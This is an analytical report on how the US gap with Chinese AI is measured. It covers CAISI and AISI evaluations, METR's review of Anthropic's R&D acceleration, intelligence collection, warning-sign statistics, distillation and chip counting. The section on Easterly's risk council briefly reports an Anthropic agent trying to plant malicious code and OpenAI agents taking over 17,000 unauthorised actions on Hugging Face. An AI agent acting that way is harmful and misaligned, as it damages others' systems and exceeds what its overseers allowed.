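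Measuring how AI affects real-world work requires a different kind of study. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how AI affects programmers now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

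### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

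CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

By April 2026 the gap had narrowed. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. CAISI has since stopped publishing such evaluations.

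Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, called the first of these tests proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Because he so plainly wanted a particular answer, readers may wonder whether CAISI chose its tests to produce it. CAISI has a fairly good reply. It committed to a set of benchmarks before it had DeepSeek V4's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to show that it was running the model properly. It has also published results that don't favor American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less money, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

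CAISI's security comparisons are easier to fault. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, it tested most of the American models with their companies' filters running and the Chinese models without any added filters. That is a sensible comparison for a business that plans to run a Chinese model on its own computers, where there is no filter unless it adds one. But it is an unfair comparison of the models themselves, because most of the American ones had extra protection.

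### How to calculate a lag in months

CAISI's figure of eight months comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and better odds on anything easier. CAISI collected the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and had a computer find the abilities and difficulties that fitted them best, with each of the five fields counting equally. It then expressed ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

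On that scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

To express a gap in scores as months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and draws a trend line for each country. The lag is the distance between the two lines along the time axis. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

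The statistical error in V4's score is only 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the top American score rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, V4 was about as good as American models that were only two months old.

One reason is that some tests have become so easy that good models get similar scores. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a graduate-level science test, they scored 90% and 91%. Their scores differed more on PortBench, where V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, where they scored 46% and 63%.

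V4 may have done worse on private questions partly because it had seen the public ones in training. But it also trailed by 14 points on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public, so there must be another reason too. Many of the tests on which V4 did badly involve long tasks with many steps, and it may be weaker at those.

The table shows how the lag varies by test. For CAISI's results on GLM-5.2, the lag is the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched.

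| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
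| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI treats results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack, the evaluators also can't always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

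How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best American models depends on how success is defined. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, which suggests a lag of about three months. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a clearer gap on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in web-browser software. The best American models got as far as running their own code on the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

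Measuring the gap in time also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may be better off with the cheaper model, even though its skills are behind.

Officials already plan around these figures. Help Net Security reports that Haigh forecast that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, citing a lag of four to six months. The forecast assumes that the lag will hold after an unusually large jump at the frontier. AISI had cautioned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that American models made that spring.

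### Models that outsiders cannot test

CAISI could examine DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 so thoroughly because their developers had published the parameters. Without needing anyone's permission, it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. CAISI can also repeat the test on exactly the same model in five years.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet published its parameters. CAISI and AISI could run only some of their tests, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wide. If a model stays closed, evaluators also depend on a company that can see their questions, change the model between tests or close their account.

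Analysts cannot test a model that a foreign laboratory has not released. They have to infer its ability from the laboratory's papers, the timing of its earlier releases, the chips it can use and whatever intelligence agencies collect in secret. The "eight months behind" figure therefore compares only released models, and either country may have a better one in-house.

AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest AI models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Officials could then learn what AI can do long after the companies do, according to Inc. Russia's account of the letter.

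### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best public example of what an outsider can learn from inside a company. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

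Like CAISI, METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

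Internal access raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had already published alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, an analyst could reasonably have seen one big jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

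Access also let METR look for causes of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. People had answered quickly, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's own trial with software developers had also given it good reason to be cautious.

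The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list important evidence it was unable to discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster.

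That is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but a poor reason to keep it from a government that can protect secrets. The most important material Anthropic cut from the public version is METR's analysis of what might stop further progress over the next twelve months. METR saw no major obstacle, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it had no confidence in its conclusion. An official deciding whether to prepare for still faster progress would want to read that analysis.

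The measurement has two weaknesses that even full access would not fix. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR used the same access to check a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

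## Intelligence on foreign AI programmes

METR was able to spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic because the company agreed. Chinese laboratories are unlikely to give the US government similar access, so intelligence agencies do much of the work of assessing them.

The agencies do three jobs on foreign AI programmes that are easy to confuse. Collection means gathering information, such as a satellite photograph, an intercepted email or a job advertisement. Warning means telling a leader about a particular development early enough to act on it. Net assessment means comparing two rivals over the long term, including both sides' strengths, weaknesses and likely reactions.

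Collection is learning, for example, that a Chinese company has leased a large data centre. Warning is telling the White House that the company is probably a month away from a model that can break into well-defended networks. Net assessment is judging whether AI will help the Chinese or the American armed forces more over the next decade, which an agency cannot do just by collecting more facts and issuing more warnings.

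### What each kind of source can show

Open sources are the cheapest form of intelligence, and they are unusually rich on Chinese AI because the laboratories publish so much. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, used them to describe Chinese laboratories' methods in detail to a US House committee in April. For example, DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computation needed for "attention", the step in which a model determines which earlier words are relevant to the next one, and Z.ai then adopted it. Anyone who read the papers could see both the idea and its spread. Open sources are limited, however, because laboratories decide what to publish and when.

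Satellite images show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and they work well for finding large, unusual buildings. They revealed that China was building a laser fusion laboratory bigger than its American counterpart, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A data centre is less distinctive, and a photograph of its roof doesn't show which chips are inside or what they are computing.

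Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so no single site has to be enormous. They also doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption would reliably show what the chips are doing, and recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. They were writing about treaties, under which the monitored country would allow at least some inspection, while intelligence agencies have to work without such access.

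Intercepted communications can show much more, including the test scores a team sends its manager, an order for servers or an argument about a failed training run. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to target Chinese laboratories' executives, lead researchers and computer systems, as well as regulators, chip companies and the firms that service the laboratories' computers. The most valuable find would be a copy of an unreleased model, which the agency could test as thoroughly as CAISI tested DeepSeek's. Without one, analysts have to judge from the intercepts whether a laboratory has made a real advance or a manager is exaggerating.

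Human sources can explain what documents leave out, such as why a laboratory dropped a line of research or what party officials asked it to do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well for checking a wide range of claims, but the whistleblowers they describe would be supported by a treaty. Someone who passes secrets from a Chinese laboratory to the CIA risks prison or worse. A single employee also sees only part of the work and may misunderstand it.

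None of these methods is good at finding an algorithmic advance before its owner reveals it. A better training technique may be a few pages of code that a dozen people understand, and it needs no new building. Its inventors may not know how much it matters until they have tried it on a large model.

Intentions are harder still to assess, since leaders may not have made up their minds. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, judges that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose tool for factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Both can be right, since "leader" has no agreed meaning, but an official who believed only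 the ODNI would expect different things from Beijing than one who believed only Chan.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that V3's final training run had cost less than $6 million. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

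Signs of DeepSeek's progress had been public since 2023. The Cipher Brief cites Chinese press profiles from that year that described the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence and its 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, had written about DeepSeek several times. Hangzhou was also running China's largest "computing voucher" scheme, which repaid AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for computing time.

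Some of these clues seem stronger in hindsight than they would have at the time. Many start-ups announce grand aims and rent large offices, and a city's subsidies don't show which local company will succeed. DeepSeek's own releases were stronger evidence. It released V2 in May 2024, and the model's low price set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In November it put a preview of R1 online.

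Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, as were many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because most of the agencies' work is secret and officials may have forgotten a warning. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

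The public evidence suggests that intelligence agencies paid too little attention to DeepSeek, rather than that they couldn't collect information about it. Anyone could download its V3 model and the paper describing it for a month before the markets reacted. The Cipher Brief argues that the agencies still devote most of their resources to traditional security threats rather than foreign technology, and DeepSeek was a small commercial company with no obvious military role.

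A failure of analysis also exaggerated the news once it arrived. The famous cost figure covered only rented chip time for the last training run. It left out salaries and earlier experiments, so it did not show that $6 million was enough to build a frontier model. An analyst who understood the paper could have alerted officials to the model's ability in December, then reassured them about its cost in January.

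The Cipher Brief recommends letting intelligence analysts consult American companies more freely. Analysts now face bureaucratic hurdles because their agencies treat these conversations as foreign intelligence collection. Easier contact would probably help, but it would not have fully solved the problem, because many of the people the analysts would have called were surprised too.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

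In July 1949, US intelligence misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. It estimated that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949.

The evidence about DeepSeek was public, but in 1949 American analysts had very little information from inside the Soviet bomb programme. They reasoned from what they could estimate, such as how much uranium the Soviets could mine, and from how long the work had taken the United States. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which spared its scientists some of the work.

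An estimate of Chinese AI based on China's chip supply could go wrong in the same way. Chips limit how much computing a laboratory can do, as uranium limited how many bombs the Soviets could build. But an analyst can't tell from the supply of either how far a rival has advanced by copying someone else's work.

The United States did at least find out quickly. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, evidently because news of the debris had not reached the people who wrote it. Training an AI model produces no equivalent of this debris, so a laboratory can finish training a dangerous model without anything detectable leaving the building.

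### How much a warning sign should change an estimate

Intelligence agencies try to reduce surprises through a practice called indications and warning. Analysts list signs that would probably precede an event, then watch for them. A laboratory hiding a major advance might stop publishing, restrict its researchers' travel or rent far more computing power than its products need.

Each of those signs has innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private instead of publishing the parameters. They might have something to hide, or they might be doing this because it is hard to make money from a model that anyone can download.

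A calculation shows how much weight such evidence deserves. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a given laboratory is hiding a major advance. They are watching for a set of signs that would appear 80% of the time if the advance exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The signs appear. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden advance is now

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

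Among 1,000 such laboratories, 50 would be hiding an advance, and 40 of those would show the signs. Of the 950 hiding nothing, 95 would also show the signs. So of the 135 laboratories showing the signs, 40 would be hiding an advance.

An alarm from a fairly good warning system raises the probability that a suspicion is correct from 5% to 30%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 1%.

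The starting estimate of 5% matters as much as the signs do. An analyst who started at 1% would reach only 7% on the same evidence, while one who started at 20% would reach 67%. Nobody has a record of past hidden AI advances to calculate the right starting estimate from, so two competent analysts can agree on the evidence and still give a president opposite advice.

A second, independent set of equally reliable signs would raise the 30% to 77%. But signs in AI often share a cause. A company about to launch an ordinary product may rent more chips and publish less at the same time, and an analyst who counts these as independent evidence will be far too confident.

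Analysts can also wait for stronger signs before raising an alarm. If they wait for signs that appear in half of cases with a hidden advance but only 1% of cases without one, an alarm has a 72% chance of being correct. But they will miss half of the hidden advances instead of a fifth.

### What false alarms cost

If analysts checked one laboratory every week, and each check had a 10% chance of a false alarm, they would raise about five false alarms a year. Leaders would soon stop treating the alarms as urgent.

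Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race between the United States and China would press companies in both countries to release models faster and with less safety testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. A mistaken report that China had caught up could have much the same effect if companies and governments believed it.

A warning can also become a reason to attack. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Bush administration used those claims to justify invading in March 2003, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that feared a rival's AI might sabotage a data centre or hack into a laboratory. If it attacked whenever its analysts saw a 30% chance that a laboratory was hiding something, and their estimates were accurate, about seven in ten attacks would hit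 a laboratory that was hiding nothing.

Missing a real advance could also be very damaging. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar.

Responding to an alarm is therefore worthwhile if the probability of the threat, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent, exceeds the expense and harm of the response itself. A 30% probability easily justifies collecting more intelligence on the laboratory or repairing vulnerable networks faster, which would be useful even if the alarm proved false. An attack on another nuclear power is harder to justify, because it could cause more harm than it was meant to prevent.

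### Two proposals for better warning

The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, with one leadership, one building and shared computer systems. Analysts there and in several other agencies would see all the raw intelligence from human sources and intercepts on those targets, instead of only the reports each agency chose to circulate. They would warn leaders about evasion of chip controls, broken promises on managing risk and imminent dangers from Chinese AI. The agencies would also hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect.

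Shared access would address the problem that the CIA memorandum of September 1949 illustrates, where one part of government had evidence that another needed. But every extra reader of raw intelligence could leak it, and a leak about a source in a small Chinese laboratory might easily identify that source. The agencies could limit the risk by removing identifying details, though analysts sometimes need those details to judge whether a source is reliable.

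Choosing targets is also difficult. A 2023 list of important Chinese AI companies would certainly have included Alibaba and Baidu but might well have left out DeepSeek. A joint mission with a fixed list could build its expertise around the wrong companies.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a lighter arrangement in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). Technical leaders from American AI companies and top intelligence and security officials would meet weekly as an AI risks council. They would review accidents, near misses and new abilities, including whatever the agencies had learned about foreign models. They would then consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for what they saw and what the government should do if it were true.

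The council would write a classified assessment each week, setting out the evidence for and against each scenario and what it did not know. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks the government could do this without a new agency or law. Her model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which she built to bring competing technology companies together with officials to share information on threats. She admits that it lacked a regular schedule and the power to make anything happen.

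Easterly supports her case with the September 11 attacks, the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, all of which followed warnings that people discounted. A fair test of early warning would also count the times when similar memos circulated and no disaster followed, though no famous commissions have examined those cases. She accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action, but a council that meets every week to imagine the worst plausible scenario will produce many alarming ones.

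It would also know far more about American models than Chinese ones. Easterly's main examples are an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code and a group of OpenAI agents that took more than 17,000 unauthorised actions inside Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. There would be no Chinese executives to describe similar accidents in China. The American executives would be helping to assess their competitors and would have a commercial reason to find Chinese progress alarming.

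The council still seems worth trying, partly because it would be easy to abandon. Its members could record a probability for each scenario and check a year later how often they had been right.

### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

US intelligence agencies' main public statement on foreign AI is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey of dangers to the United States. In the March 2026 edition, ODNI (2026) calls AI a defining technology of the century and China the most capable competitor. It attributes China's progress in spreading AI at home and abroad to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The section on AI is about a page long and does not name any Chinese laboratory or estimate how far ahead the United States is.

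AI has become more prominent in US intelligence assessments since 2024, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The 2024 edition warned that governments would use generative AI for repression abroad, and the 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes. The new edition covers AI in war much more extensively and barely mentions disinformation. Russia and China still use AI-made propaganda, but Defense One notes that the Trump administration has dismantled American programmes against misinformation. Changes in these assessments may therefore reflect changes in what leaders want to read about.

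Attribution can also change as a claim is repeated. Defense One reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had described an August 2025 extortion campaign that used AI as a Chinese operation. In its written statement to the Senate, ODNI (2026) attributed the campaign to "cyber actors" without naming a country.

The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faults the assessment for understating cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The public assessment gives no estimate of the American lead, though the agencies may have one in classified reports. It lists foreign threats without weighing them against American strengths, so a reader cannot use it to work out who is ahead.

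### Who is ahead depends on the comparison

The United States leads by several months in the ability of its released models. Its lead in compute is much larger, and Anthropic cites an estimate that it would be about elevenfold if Washington tightened its controls. It also leads in investment. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

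Chinese and American models are closer in adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic replies that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones. Each side cites a measure that favours it. Downloads exaggerate the use of Chinese models because a download is free and the model may never be used, while sales figures leave out every company that runs a free model on its own computers.

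In robotics, Chan thinks American firms have the best software but may struggle to match China's manufacturing. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Military use is the hardest to compare, partly because analysts disagree about how quickly an army can put a new model to work. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a model's new abilities in weeks. The two claims may be about different weapons. A hacking unit can start using a better model as soon as it has a copy, but a drone force also needs drones, trained crews and commanders who trust the software. An eight-month lead could therefore be decisive in cyber operations but nearly irrelevant to a tank battle.

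#### Several races or one

Chan mainly argues that China is running several AI races rather than one. Chinese companies work on efficiency because they are short of chips and capital. The Chinese government wants AI used in the physical economy, where China already has the factories. Chan concedes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered.

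Anthropic also sees several contests, in intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience, but considers intelligence the most important. It argues that better models attract more users and increasingly help to build the next models, so a lead in compute would grow into a lasting lead in AI.

The company describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying its models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains more from AI than the United States does because it puts its models to use faster.

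As that second scenario shows, Anthropic agrees with Chan that when models are nearly equal, the country that uses them better comes out ahead. They disagree about whether export controls can create a gap large enough to matter. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term while pushing it to build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology. Anthropic sees little evidence that this industry will challenge the American lead, and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

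Anthropic has a commercial stake in the answer, since it sells closed models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones and would benefit from each of the policies it recommends. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its choice of scenarios favours its conclusion. It leaves out a future in which China catches up despite tighter US controls, and one in which the United States relaxes them and stays ahead. A proper net assessment would include both, because it has to consider how a rival might respond.

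### Why Chinese models have stayed close

The United States has much more compute, yet the gap between the two countries' models is small. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory can open thousands of accounts with an American company, ask its model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official called distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

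Chan had taken the second view in April. He considers the distillation campaigns serious but argues that they can improve a model only so far. He also argues that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers, and he lists more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad as other likely causes. Anthropic, which says Chinese laboratories have distilled its models, puts more weight on distillation and evasion of the chip controls but also credits the laboratories' talent.

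The dispute matters because each cause calls for a different remedy. If the main cause is distillation, American companies could widen the gap by policing their accounts. If it is rented chips, the remedy is the November 2026 export rule. But if Chinese researchers have become very good at doing more with fewer chips, neither measure will do much, and tighter controls may encourage them to get even better at it.

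These causes reinforce one another, so it may be impossible to say how much of the progress each explains. Anthropic notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so smuggled chips make copied answers more useful. More efficient training makes both more useful.

Analysts can ask how a Chinese laboratory would fare if it could no longer copy American models. American companies' account records show how many questions suspected copiers asked, but not how much the answers improved a Chinese model. The best evidence would come from cutting off a laboratory's access and seeing whether its next model fell further behind than its rivals' models did. An intelligence agency that could also read the laboratory's internal test results would learn the answer sooner.

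CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did relatively badly on some unpublished tests. Distillation could explain this, since a copied model might do best on the kinds of question its makers had copied, but other explanations fit the result equally well.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

For half a century, the US government had an office for comparisons of this kind, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which opened in 1973 to study the military competition with the Soviet Union. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the office's task as finding each side's advantages and weaknesses, following trends, and identifying future problems and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran the office until 2015. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and it looked 20 to 30 years ahead.

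On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), he directed officials to move civilian staff to other posts and return military staff to their services. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, 2025). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks politics was at least part of the reason for the closure. A Pentagon social media account had accused the office of taking part in what it called the "Russian collusion hoax", a reference to the investigations of Trump's 2016 campaign.

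Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget and lower standing, but the post of director may not have survived. In its June 2026 list of senior officials, the Department of Defense (2026) still records the post as abolished in March 2025 and names no successor. The director had been a principal adviser to the defence secretary, so losing the post would matter more than losing some research money.

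A horizon of 20 to 30 years suits submarines better than AI, where eight months is a substantial lead. The office's method would still be useful over a shorter period, because it requires analysts to study how each side might react to the other. The Cipher Brief proposes that the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, should regularly compare countries' positions in important technologies. The results would go to Congress and the public with the annual threat assessment.

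Analysts comparing American and Chinese AI will need to know both equally well. Andrew Marshall's staff at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment could ask the US Navy about its own submarines, but companies develop American AI and can decline to answer analysts' questions.

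## Counting AI chips, their owners and their users

AI chips should be easier to measure than a rival's ideas or intentions, because only a handful of factories make them and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. But an official who asks how much compute a country has could mean the chips it owns, the chips on its soil or the chips its companies use, all of which differ from the total number of chips that exist.

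Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents 10,000 H100 chips in the Malaysian state of Johor from Oracle, an American cloud company. The chips add 10,000 to the world total, but they correctly count as American in a table of owners, Malaysian in a table of locations and Chinese in a table of users. In a similar real case, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, treats a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of what Chinese firms use abroad.

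Which table to use depends on the decision. Someone planning Malaysia's electricity supply needs to know where the chips are. An American official who wants to cut off a tenant in a crisis needs to know who owns them, and one who wants to know what a Chinese laboratory could train needs to know who uses them. The user can change quickly, without any chip having to move or change owner. In early November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Chips can also have a location and an owner but no user, like the H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission.

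### Dividing revenue by price

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates most of the world's stock from companies' accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but does not consistently break it down by chip model, so an analyst has to estimate the split from executives' comments. Dividing each model's revenue by a typical price gives the number of chips, which the analyst then converts into H100 equivalents (H100e).

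The example calculation below uses Nvidia's financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, when its computing revenue was $102.3 billion. It assumes that 97% of this, or $99.2 billion, came from hardware. Of that hardware revenue, it assumes that $11 billion came from Blackwell chips, 13% from the H20, and the rest from the H100 and H200. The chip prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

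| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.57 million |

The H20 made up a quarter of the chips but less than 5% of the compute.

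Price is the main source of error. Nvidia sold 3 million H100s and H200s if their average price was $25,000, but 2.35 million if it was $32,000. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some buy whole servers, which cost more per chip.

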